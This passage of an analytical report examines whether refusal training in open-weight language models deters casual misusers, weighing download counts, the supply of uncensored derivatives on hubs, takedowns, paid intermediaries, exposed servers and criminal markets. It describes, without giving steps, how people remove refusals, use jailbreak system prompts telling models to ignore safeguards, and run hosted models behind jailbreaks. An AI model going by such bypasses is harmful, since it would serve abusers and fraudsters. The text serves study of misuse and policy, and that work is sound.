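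This method can find models that a keyword search would miss. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models that it had labelled uncensored, and all 84 were, so the true error rate is probably below 4 per cent. But that rate is per model, not per download. A few very popular models account for much of the download total, so one debatable label can change the total by millions.

The clearest example is the model with more than 19 million downloads, Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French developer Mistral. Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. Mistral-7B-v0.1 fits that definition because Mistral never trained it to refuse. But it is not an uncensored derivative, since it had no refusal training to remove. Like other base models, it is an unlikely choice for a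 casual misuser who wants a chatbot. Developers and researchers download base models in large numbers to build other models on them.

Leaving out Mistral-7B-v0.1 would reduce the total to about 160 million, so this model accounts for only a small part of the difference between the papers. The definition also covers other base models and chat models built on base models without refusal training. The rest of the difference could come from these, or from derivatives that Sokhansanj's keywords did not match.

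Downloads of chat models that never learned to refuse count against the second premise, because refusal training has no more effect on the people who run them than on people who run uncensored derivatives. Most downloads of base models do not, because those users are usually not looking for a chatbot. A count made to test the premise would therefore include ready-to-use models that comply, whatever their origin, and leave out both base models and role-play models that still refuse. Neither paper provides such a count. Based on both papers, the true figure could be somewhat below 43 million or well above it.

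### The totals in 2026

Open-weight models have become far more popular since those papers collected their data. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 leading language models, excluding other kinds such as image generators. They put the cumulative total at 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the 339 million of a year earlier. Elsewhere their report gives the total as "over 3 billion", but its figures for Chinese, American and European models add up to the lower number. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these downloads and Llama models for 476 million.

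In its August update, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models since the start of the year, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Hugging Face's figures for the same period were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Part of the gap between the two Qwen figures may come from Alibaba's own distribution platform, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's counter doesn't cover.

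Three of the available totals are close to two billion, but they measure quite different things:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of every kind, at most one download per user per day | June 2020 to August 2025 | 2.2 billion |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 2.04 billion |
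| Hugging Face, as reported by TNW | Qwen models only | January to August 2026 | 2.045 billion |

The 2.2 billion figure is uncertain, since the introduction to the paper it comes from gives 1.7 billion. Dividing Sokhansanj's 43.1 million by 2.2 billion gives 2 per cent, which is not a meaningful estimate of uncensored models' market share because the two figures count different things. The 43.1 million includes repeat downloads on the same day. The 2.2 billion excludes those but includes image generators and search tools, which the 43.1 million leaves out.

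None of these reports gives a total for uncensored derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives of every kind, according to Constellation Research. But people make derivatives for many reasons, such as adding a language or making a model smaller, so that figure doesn't show how many comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj's comparison from September 2025 is therefore still the best one, even though downloads of the stock model in it have since more than tripled. The uncensored total will have risen too, and without a new count there is no way to know which grew faster.

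The number of uncensored models is an even poorer guide to use than the number of downloads, because most models on the hub are rarely downloaded. By August 2026, according to theCUBE Research, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face had stated in the spring that 200 models accounted for 49.6 per cent. That seems to be a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for 2,875 models, a set made up of the 200 most popular in each of 265 weeks. Either way, a few thousand more uncensored derivatives might attract many users or almost none.

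### How many downloads are of chat models?

Most downloads on Hugging Face are not of chatbots. Trained annotators working for Longpre and colleagues examined 2,875 popular models. In 2025, models that generate text received 20.3 per cent of downloads, image generators 23.0 per cent, and models that classify text or convert it into numbers for search 22.9 per cent. Only 6.5 per cent of downloads went to models with recorded instruction training, and 4.1 per cent to models with recorded reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of refusal training. These two figures depend on what developers disclosed, so the true shares may be higher.

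Most downloads are also of small models. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million weights, about a twentieth of the size of a typical model for home use. theCUBE Research reports that by August 2026, models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size. Some of these models are large enough for conversation, such as Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model with about 600 million weights, which Lambert and Brand list at 108 million downloads. But a model of that size writes clumsily and knows little, so many of its downloads probably come from software tests and simple automated tasks.

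Hugging Face considers the preference for small models real, though it acknowledges that automated systems inflate their download counts. Small models' total is also higher because developers release many more of them than large ones. When Hugging Face compared the most popular models in each size class, it found that typical ones with between one and nine billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion.

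Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads among the language models that Lambert and Brand track. The largest group, with a third of the total, is models with seven to nine billion weights, which can run on many home computers. As of May 2026, the most downloaded models in that group were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 152.4 million downloads, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 133.8 million.

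Reflection AI's comparison of 13 open-weight models, discussed in the previous section, covered mostly large, recent ones. Only one of them, gpt-oss-120b, appears in Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most popular models in each size class, partly because many of the others were not yet available in May. A casual misuser with an ordinary computer is more likely to run a small Llama or Qwen model. The five stock models Sokhansanj tested included both families, but five is too few to show what such a person would encounter.

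### The share among users and the share among misusers

Even if all these problems disappeared and Hugging Face could establish that 98 per cent of the people who run open-weight chat models run stock versions, it would not follow that about 98 per cent of misusers encounter refusals. Misusers may choose their models differently from everyone else.

Suppose that of 1,000 users, 980 run stock models and 20 run uncensored derivatives, and that ten of the 1,000 are misusers. If misusers chose models as other people do, about 98 per cent of them would run stock models. But with the same overall stock share of 98 per cent, all ten could be running uncensored derivatives, in which case refusals would reach none of them, or all ten could be running stock models, in which case refusals would reach them all.

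The table shows some of the possibilities. The third column compares a misuser's chance of running an uncensored derivative with another user's chance.

| Misusers with an uncensored derivative | Other users with one | Misuser's relative chance | Misusers with a stock model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20 of 990 | Zero | 10 |
| 2 of 10 | 18 of 990 | 11 times as high | 8 |
| 5 of 10 | 15 of 990 | 33 times as high | 5 |
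| 10 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 99 times as high | 0 |

With these numbers, most misusers run stock models if a misuser is less than 33 times as likely as another user to run an uncensored derivative. The true ratio could be that high, because misusers have an unusually strong reason to want a model that complies. Someone who wants help with blackmail may be refused at the first attempt, while someone who uses a chatbot to summarise documents may never be refused and so may never look for an uncensored model.

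There are also reasons to expect a smaller difference. Many people want uncensored models for lawful purposes, such as writing violent or erotic fiction, so the 20 may include few misusers. Casual misusers also put little effort into searching and may not know that uncensored derivatives exist. Download counts can't show which of these effects is stronger.

The share of misusers who run uncensored derivatives can't be greater than the number of people who run those models divided by the number of misusers. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 users run uncensored derivatives and ten are misusers, so all ten misusers could be running them. If only two users ran uncensored derivatives, the limit would be 20 per cent, and at least eight of the ten misusers would have to be running stock models. A low uncensored share is therefore strong evidence for the second premise only if misusers clearly outnumber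 the users of uncensored derivatives. Nobody knows whether they do, because download counts don't show how many users are misusers.

Critics of refusal training can make the same mistake. The 179 million downloads that Lin and colleagues report do not show that misusers have abandoned stock models, even if every download was of a ready-to-use model that complies. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users ran uncensored derivatives. All ten misusers could still be among the other 800. Growth in uncensored downloads might likewise come entirely from novelists and hobbyists.

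### What evidence would test the premise?

More detailed download data from Hugging Face would give a much better estimate of *u*, but the share among misusers would still be unknown. The company can evidently tell users apart to some extent, because Longpre and colleagues used its internal records to count one download per user per day. It could use the same records to report how many users downloaded only stock models, only uncensored derivatives, or both, and in what order. If many people downloaded a stock model and then an uncensored derivative of the same model a few hours later, that would suggest that they switched because of refusals, though it would not show what they wanted.

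To measure that share, researchers have to start from cases of misuse and identify which model was used. They could take criminal cases, seized computers or a company's incident reports, and record whether the person ran a stock model, an uncensored derivative or something else. They could also examine the requests people send to running systems, pick out the harmful ones, and see which models received them. A survey could ask people which models they use and why, but many misusers would not answer honestly.

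A fairly small random sample of misusers would be more informative than billions of downloads. If 40 out of 50 had run stock models, the true share would probably be between about two-thirds and nine-tenths, and the second premise would be well supported. But choosing the 50 at random would be difficult. Police and companies mostly learn about people who were careless or did visible damage. Careless people may be more likely to use whatever model is easiest to find, whereas someone who runs an uncensored derivative at home and sends a single threatening letter may never appear in any record. Sampling requests has a different weakness, because one frustrated person may send the same request several times to a stock model that refuses, which would exaggerate the share of misusers who use stock models.

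## How easily can a newcomer get an uncensored version?

A newcomer who asks for a popular open-weight model without specifying a version usually gets the stock one. Getting an uncensored version takes only a little more effort, because other people have already removed the refusals, compressed the result and uploaded it. The second premise, that casual misusers run stock models, therefore depends less on their skill than on whether they know uncensored versions exist and look for one.

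### Who chooses the version

Developers often put a new open-weight model on their own chat site. DeepSeek did this with a flagship model whose weights, according to Simon Willison's Weblog, take up 690 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. Visitors to such a site can use only the version the developer chooses, not a derivative. But the refusals they get there don't show that refusal training in the released weights deters casual misuse. A company could release weights that answer everything and still run a model that refuses on its own site, without visitors noticing any difference. Refusal training in the released weights matters only where somebody else runs the model.

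Third-party hosts run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, so customers can choose only from the models a host offers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025. It was on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many such hosts. OpenRouter's page still listed an uncensored model in 2026. According to the marketplace's usage figures, that model received about 20.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of prompts a day and produced about 2.2 million tokens of answers. If a typical answer is 300 tokens long, the model gives roughly 7,000 answers a day, but how many people use it, and for what purposes, is unknown.

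Most customers of such hosts seem to stay with the well-known developers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, found that demand was concentrated on a few model families and persisted as new versions came out. But other hosts serve different customers, and one listed 781 models under its "uncensored" filter in 2026. The one-in-529 figure therefore fairly describes a mainstream marketplace, but not everything a customer can find by looking at other hosts.

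People usually run models on a home computer through a desktop program that downloads whichever model they pick from its built-in catalogue. In Ollama, entering only the name of a popular model family generally downloads a compressed copy of its instruction-following version, with the refusal training intact. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a case study of widely used software for running models locally, points out that such software moves the computation onto people's own machines without necessarily decentralising how they find models. A central hub still influences which models are ready to run and easy to see.

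The defaults on this route favour stock models, but uncensored ones are easy to find. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that Ollama's registry also carries a family of uncensored models, which can be installed with a single command, just like stock models. In mid-2026, Hugging Face's model list showed uncensored derivatives, including one with 437,000 downloads, beside ordinary releases. A person scrolling through that list could come across an uncensored model without searching for it.

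Official releases can even be harder to download than unofficial copies. Some developers require a login to download a model, but third parties who re-upload it don't have to, as Sokhansanj notes. An impatient newcomer may therefore choose a third party's copy. That copy may well be the original model repackaged, but the newcomer can judge it only by the uploader's description.

### How many uncensored versions there are

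10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used several dozen keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and also collected everything that 15 known, prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. 10a Labs then used GPT-5 to sort them and reject 30 per cent as false matches. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were repackaged copies of these. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets.

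Uploads of original uncensored models rose sharply after someone released a program in late 2025 that automates the removal of refusals. People uploaded about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had produced at least one such model rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The program can't explain the whole increase. It accounts for a little over half of the new originals, and people made roughly 150 a month in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. That average covers nearly two years, so if output was already climbing by the autumn of 2025, the jump at that point was smaller than the difference between the two averages.

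Once a model has one uncensored version, more versions of it help a newcomer little. Faster production matters more because it makes recent models available uncensored. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of altered versions followed OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found derivatives of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face that November.

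The model families that people download most are also the ones they alter most. Based on shares from 10a Labs, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for about 30 per cent of the uncensored repositories, so a newcomer who has heard of a popular model can probably find an uncensored version of it.

Small models, with three to eight billion weights, make up 41 per cent of the entries, and 10a Labs notes that consumer graphics cards and laptops handle this range most readily. Compression commonly stores each weight in half a byte, so a model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Small models also take less computing power to alter and convert, which suits hobbyists working on their own machines.

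### Who makes the copies

Repackaged copies average about 2.4 per original, but they are unevenly spread. One account's 192 originals have roughly 1,800 copies made by other people, more than nine each. Without that account, the average falls to just under two, and many originals may have no copy at all. Several of the 8,164 copies may also be the same model in different file formats, which would leave a newcomer fewer distinct models to choose from.

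Removing refusals and repackaging models are largely separate activities. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that produce uncensored models also make repackaged copies. The busiest repackaging account takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its request pages. This split helps unskilled users because one person can publish an altered model in a form convenient only for developers, and somebody else will convert it for a laptop.

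Three accounts made 2,905, 936 and 364 of the copies, or 52 per cent in total. The smallest describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so copying may be more concentrated than the number of accounts suggests. Its owner has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones seem incidental. Much of the supply that newcomers depend on may therefore come from people who convert whatever is popular and have no particular interest in removing refusals.

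The study has weaknesses that affect these figures. 10a Labs classified repositories with a single pass by GPT-5 and did not check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how many it misclassified or how many real ones it rejected. The study also reports no tests of whether the models comply. The researchers collected everything from 15 prolific accounts but used keywords to find the others, so they probably missed more models from small accounts than from large ones, which would make production look more concentrated than it is. They measured the supply of models only on Hugging Face, leaving out the Chinese hub ModelScope, private repositories and direct downloads.

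These flaws could change the totals by thousands, but they are much less likely to overturn the finding that matters for the second premise, that ready-to-run uncensored copies of popular small models are plentiful.

### Why the published counts differ

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that at the end of May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labeled with the name of one method for removing refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models with at least one of three labels. Casper had found about 7,000 the previous November by searching for two labels.

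| Source | What it counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching a long list of words, including "roleplay" | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models inferred to be uncensored, including some base models | 2025 | 11,598 |
| Casper | Models found by searching two labels | November 2025 | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | Originals and repackaged copies, without blends or datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 11,635 |
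| NPR | Models under one label | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged with any of three labels | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

The supply of uncensored models almost certainly grew between 2025 and the summer of 2026, even though the table's figures for 2026 are lower. Those figures are based on narrower labels, and a count of tags misses models whose uploaders put the word only in the name or description. Some of the larger totals include role-play models that may still refuse, or base models that never learned to refuse. Only the 3,471 originals are relevant for counting separate acts of removing refusals, but a count of what a newcomer could download and run should include copies, because most home users need them.

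Of these sources, only NPR gives counts for the same label at two dates, and they show a tenfold rise. That probably overstates the growth in uncensored models as a whole. The paper that laid the scientific foundations for the method was published in 2024, so few models could have carried the label that year, and derivatives made by older methods would not have carried it at all. 10a Labs found that the number of originals uploaded each month rose nearly fourfold, which is a better guide to the recent pace, though it does not measure the accumulated total.

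### What hubs forbid and what they remove

A hub could make uncensored derivatives harder to find by deleting them, but Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* why this is difficult to do well. A model can contain objectionable content, as a video can, but it is also an open-ended tool whose harm depends on how people use it. Hubs have responded with licences, access limits and automated checks.

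Hugging Face's policy mostly concerns the purpose of a model. Stokel-Walker reports that it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has merely lost its refusals was not necessarily designed for any of these. One clause, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas links to Australian users in *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also requires people to minimise the risk that an upload could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. A model that answers everything seems unlikely to meet that standard. The company can remove content and suspend or close accounts. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by late October 2026.

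Hugging Face's enforcement against text models looks sporadic. In early October 2026 it took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. A month later Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader. Its name did not mention offensive hacking, and users only had to accept conditions to get it. Other accounts still offered models advertised for attacks, including one that its makers said they had tested on producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest. If it removes models because of how their pages are worded, an uploader can avoid removal by rewording the page, and a newcomer can still get the same model.

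Hugging Face's record on image tools is no more reassuring. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine leading image models on the hub with one plain request to undress a person in a picture, and seven complied. AI Forensics later built a prototype that finds such tools automatically. A hub could similarly test text models by sending them harmful requests and recording which ones they answer, but it would first have to decide that failing to refuse is itself a breach of its rules. The Australian regulator eSafety's *Hugging Face* reports that the scans the company now shows users look for malicious code in a model's files. A clean result therefore doesn't show a newcomer whether the model refuses harmful requests.

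Deleting an original does not delete the copies on other accounts or hubs, and anyone who has downloaded the files can upload them again. 10a Labs therefore argues that repackaging makes the supply resistant to takedowns. This is plausible, but its researchers did not measure it. Their example is the second-largest copying account, which disappeared from Hugging Face after they had collected their data. They write that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but do not report checking how many could still be downloaded.

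Image models provide better evidence. Under pressure from payment processors, a site that shared them announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documents how users organised an archive and re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. These users had advance notice, which people don't get when a hub deletes a model overnight. But the makers of uncensored text models are also preparing for takedowns. The developer of one program that automatically removes refusal training told NPR about efforts to keep it available if the hubs take such models down.

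Takedowns could still make uncensored models harder for newcomers to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. If Hugging Face closed the three largest copying accounts, about half of the copies that 10a Labs counted would disappear from the site where a newcomer is most likely to look. Others might soon replace them, but until then, someone who tried one search and one download might well end up with a stock model, though a more patient person would find a copy elsewhere.

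### Intermediaries

A newcomer may not need to download anything, because some businesses run uncensored versions on their own servers and charge for access. In September 2026, heise online, a German technology news site, reported on a start-up that earns money from models whose refusals it has removed. According to the report, this helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse.

10a Labs describes a larger service that offers 144 text, image, video and audio models, including mainstream closed models and others that the company openly sells as uncensored. The service's standard uncensored text model costs 20 US cents per million input tokens, so a long conversation costs almost nothing. The company also commissioned a derivative model from an established producer and reports that this model refuses 2.2 per cent of requests. Community accounts then made 73 repackaged copies of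 it, so people could also run it at home.

Chat bots make access even simpler, because the user only has to send a message in an app. 10a Labs found 110 public code projects that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, for uses including general chat, sexual role-play and security work. The study counted projects rather than running bots and has no user numbers. Some projects may never have had a user other than their author, though a single successful one could serve thousands of people.

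Intermediaries, like ready-made derivatives, let people use an uncensored version without the skill to make one. Defenders of refusal training therefore can't infer from casual misusers' lack of skill that they run stock models. Suppose that none of 1,000 casual misusers could remove a model's refusals, and that 500 run stock models, 200 download a ready-made derivative and 300 use an intermediary. Refusal training would then affect only half of them. These numbers are invented, but any other division would be just as consistent with a complete lack of skill.

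A misuser who goes through an intermediary risks being identified, because the operator may be able to read and record the requests, and a paid account can leave a trail to a real person. Businesses also depend on payment companies, whose pressure led the image site to change its rules. Someone who runs a derivative at home avoids these problems. But people who put little effort into misuse are often careless and may not think about records.

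### The barriers that remain

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but few people have the hardware to run them. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, left out this obstacle when he said in November 2026 that frontier capability is now available to anyone, with no guardrails. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, as Willison notes. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about 377 gigabytes of memory, more than 20 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A casual misuser who wants an uncensored model of that size has to rent powerful machines, which takes some skill and money, or find an intermediary that runs one.

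Newcomers can easily run small uncensored models. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 can now run software that removes a model's refusals. Running a small model that someone else has already altered requires no more than that. Hardware requirements therefore hinder some kinds of misuse much more than others. A small model can write an abusive message or a passable scam email, but an unskilled person who wants help breaking into a company's network would benefit greatly from a leading model.

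Loss of quality is a weaker barrier. Sokhansanj reviews earlier research showing that removing refusals did not substantially reduce performance on general tasks, and that compressed models usually remain good enough for practical use. In Sokhansanj's own tests, modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as ones with 70 billion, so a home user who chooses a smaller file doesn't necessarily get more refusals.

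A newcomer can still choose a poor model. Sixty-one per cent of the accounts that produce uncensored models have published only one, and nobody guarantees their quality. The modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80 per cent of requests on average, so even a model that its maker calls uncensored may refuse some requests. But the files are free, and trying another takes only as long as the download.

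The remaining barrier is knowledge, which may be the most important one for people who want a quick answer. Many of them may not realise that a model comes in more than one version, or assume that an uncensored one is hard to get. Even people who have been briefed on the subject can misjudge this. After lawmakers watched a demonstration of uncensored models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that the software was readily available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that it is on ordinary public sites.

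The upload counts don't measure how many would-be misusers know this, though press coverage is presumably increasing the number. People can also easily learn it from each other. On a cybercrime forum that Alice monitored, a user who wanted AI help with scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended a program that removes them. Someone who asks on such a forum can get past this barrier with a single reply, but someone who never thinks to ask will probably keep using the version they first downloaded.

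## Which models do people who misuse AI run?

The most direct evidence about which models misusers run comes from scans of running systems, studies of applications and criminal markets, and records of attacks. Researchers have traced plenty of misuse to uncensored models and to hosted chatbots such as Claude, but almost none to stock open-weight models, whose refusals the argument from casual misuse depends on. They found so little of it mainly because of where they looked, so the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the second premise, that casual misusers mostly run stock models.

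### Models on exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet can reach it and list its models. SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, and Censys, which scans the internet, looked for such hosts over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 in 130 countries. The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days.

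Like download counts, a family name doesn't show whether a copy still refuses. 10a Labs found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that people alter Llama and Qwen most often, so the two could lead the ranking whether the hosts ran stock models or uncensored ones.

Exact model names are more informative. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for exposed Ollama hosts almost daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded the models each host listed. They found 26,087 different names. The ten most common made up 34 per cent of all listings, and none contained "uncensored" or a similar word. One of the ten names belongs to a search tool that converts text into numbers. The other nine are standard names for stock chat models and together make up about 30 per cent of listings.

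This is good evidence that stock models are common on exposed hosts, but two-thirds of the listings had less common names, and Xu and colleagues did not count how many of those names suggest an uncensored model. A standard name doesn't prove that a model is stock either, since an owner can copy a model under another name. The researchers also counted each listing once a day, so a model on a server exposed for 300 days counts 300 times.

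An older scan gave a different impression. In November 2024 the security company Trend Micro found more than 3,000 open Ollama servers hosting about 15,000 models. Judging by the names, its researchers thought that most were fine-tuned versions and that many of these were known to be jailbroken, but they gave no figure for either group. The two scans may not conflict, because many of the less common names that Xu and colleagues recorded could also belong to fine-tuned models. The mix of owners may also have changed, since an average of about 13,000 hosts were reachable each day by 2025, and newer owners may have been more inclined to install popular models.

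SentinelLABS also examined system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, used standard templates instructing the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that hosts returned.

Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site that carried Reuters' article on the survey, reports that the researchers could see the instructions for only about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5 per cent of these could enable harmful activity, which means they found potentially harmful instructions for roughly 2 per cent of all the models. SentinelLABS's own account gives neither the quarter nor the 7.5 per cent figure, so it is hard to tell what the researchers counted as potentially harmful.

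None of these figures measures how many hosts run uncensored derivatives. An owner who tells a stock model to ignore safeguards is attempting a jailbreak, and the model may still refuse. An uncensored derivative doesn't need that instruction, although its maker may include one anyway. So some of the 201 hosts could be running stock models, and hosts outside that group could be running uncensored derivatives.

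### Why exposed servers differ from private computers

The argument from casual misuse is mostly about people who run a model privately. These scans detect such people only if they have changed Ollama's default setting, and someone who wants help with a crime has an extra reason to keep the default.

Many exposed hosts aren't home computers. Xu and colleagues found a registered host name for 43 per cent of the addresses, and 57 per cent of those names pointed to cloud and hosting companies. Under one classification, SentinelLABS placed 56 per cent of its hosts on fixed telecom networks, which include home connections. Under another, it placed only 32 per cent on telecom and residential networks. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a smaller survey from April 2026, notes that an outsider can't tell whether a server is a student's side project or handles a company's customer data.

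Most of these hosts also seem to get little use. In that survey's sample of 254 European hosts, only 8 to 12 per cent had a model loaded in memory when the author checked, and the rest had models installed but idle. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data has 135 million weights, about a sixtieth the size of a typical model for home use. Its popularity suggests many owners were testing an installation rather than using a chatbot.

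Strangers can also use the hosts. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could send spam or phishing work to an exposed host while its owner pays for the electricity. They would then be using a model someone else chose, often a stock one. Casual misusers are unlikely to do this, because they would have to know that such hosts exist and how to find them.

### Two cases with visible requests

UpGuard (2025), another security company, could also read some of the requests people sent, which a list of installed models doesn't show. In March 2025 it found about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a different program for open-weight models, and 117 of them displayed the last text someone had sent. Fifty showed a standard test question and 44 showed nothing. Only three appeared to be in sustained use, all for elaborate erotic role-play. Each of the three ran a different community-made model rather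 than a stock release.

UpGuard's researchers recorded the messages on two of these servers for 24 hours. They collected 952 different messages in 108 scenarios, five of which involved sex with fictional children. This is one of the few observations of misuse that also identify the model, and no stock model was involved. But three servers are far too few to estimate what share of such operators run stock models. If half of them did, a random sample of three would have a one-in-eight chance of including none.

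Erotic role-play is also unusual because so many models have been made for it. Lin and colleagues found that makers advertised 3,446 of the 11,598 uncensored models they studied for sexual or other adult role-play, and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Even if stock models never refused, people who want role-play could choose a model that does it better. There is less reason to look for a specialised model to write a scam email.

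Operators can also produce similar content with models that have safeguards. In 2024 researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to their own cloud account and recorded what happened. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that a sex-chat service began using the key within minutes. The service used common jailbreaks to get past the hosted models' refusals, so its customers didn't need the skill to do so themselves. It made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Almost all were sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse.

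### Applications built on uncensored models

Researchers who studied applications have found far more uncensored models, but they were searching for them. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of uncensored models and related terms. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards.

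It classed the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of all the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. A security tester and a network intruder might want the same cybersecurity tool. Someone who builds a document reader on an uncensored model may just want one that won't refuse to process a medical record or a crime report.

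Lin and colleagues searched GitHub in a similar way and judged a much smaller proportion to be malicious, 6 per cent (14 of 229 applications). All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Two security professionals reviewed the projects by hand and usually agreed, whereas 10a Labs again relied on an unchecked AI classifier. The samples also come from different dates, so the real proportion could have risen. Even so, the 25 per cent figure could change a good deal with a different definition of malicious or a different reviewer.

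Neither percentage describes misusers. The 1,643 projects in the larger study had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. Users star projects they like or want to find again, so most of these projects probably have few users. The people who write such software are also more skilled than the casual misuser, though they may act as intermediaries for less skilled people.

Lin and colleagues also examined web applications, which anyone can use through a browser. They found 853 services by searching five general online directories for terms related to a lack of censorship and by using two directories of sexual chatbots. After checking what the services offered, they kept 188. They could identify the models behind only 65 of these, using settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored model.

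Of the 65 services whose models were identified, 52 (80 per cent) used an uncensored model. The models used by the other 123 are unknown, so the share of all 188 services could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of the 123 used an uncensored model, to 93 per cent, if all of them did.

Even these services, which attract customers by promising no censorship, did not rely only on uncensored models. Thirteen of the 65 used no uncensored model that the researchers could identify, and 37 of the other 52 also offered closed models or open-weight models that still had safeguards. One erotic role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, gives customers on its more expensive plans access to GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1. Its operator evidently expects some customers to pay more for a stronger model despite its refusal training. The researchers did not measure how customers divided their requests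 among the models, so the number of people using each kind of model can't be worked out from the number of services offering it.

### Criminal markets

In an earlier study from 2024, three of the same researchers started with criminal AI services and then worked out which models they used. This tests the second premise better, because the answer isn't built into the method. According to a summary by Lin and colleagues, the study covered 212 cases and identified eight models behind services that wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and produced code for exploiting software flaws. Some operators used uncensored models and others used jailbreak prompts, so sellers at that time were apparently willing to use whatever worked.

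For their later paper, the researchers searched three underground forums using 1,124 keywords taken from the names of uncensored models. They collected 16,106 listings, filtered them for terms related to language models and checked the matches by hand, which left 32. Twenty of these promoted applications, at least two of which were advertised as running an old base model rather than an uncensored derivative. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up an uncensored model at home instead of paying for a commercial criminal service.

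Those 12 listings show that beginners on such forums can get help from more skilled people. But the 32 can't show how popular uncensored models are among forum members, because a post recommending stock Llama or a ChatGPT jailbreak would have matched the keywords only if it also named an uncensored model.

Criminals continued to advertise uncensored AI services in 2026. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes one that the company believes lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that a seller on a hacking forum offers it by subscription, as an alternative to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. Ticong (2026) reports for eSecurity Planet that the security company Trellix found another, whose sellers promise ransomware and phishing kits.

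These advertisements suggest that sellers expect demand from people frustrated by mainstream chatbots. They don't show how many people buy, or what they get. An operator could add a jailbreak to a hosted model, as the sex-chat service did in 2024, and still call the result uncensored.

### Attacks and threat reports

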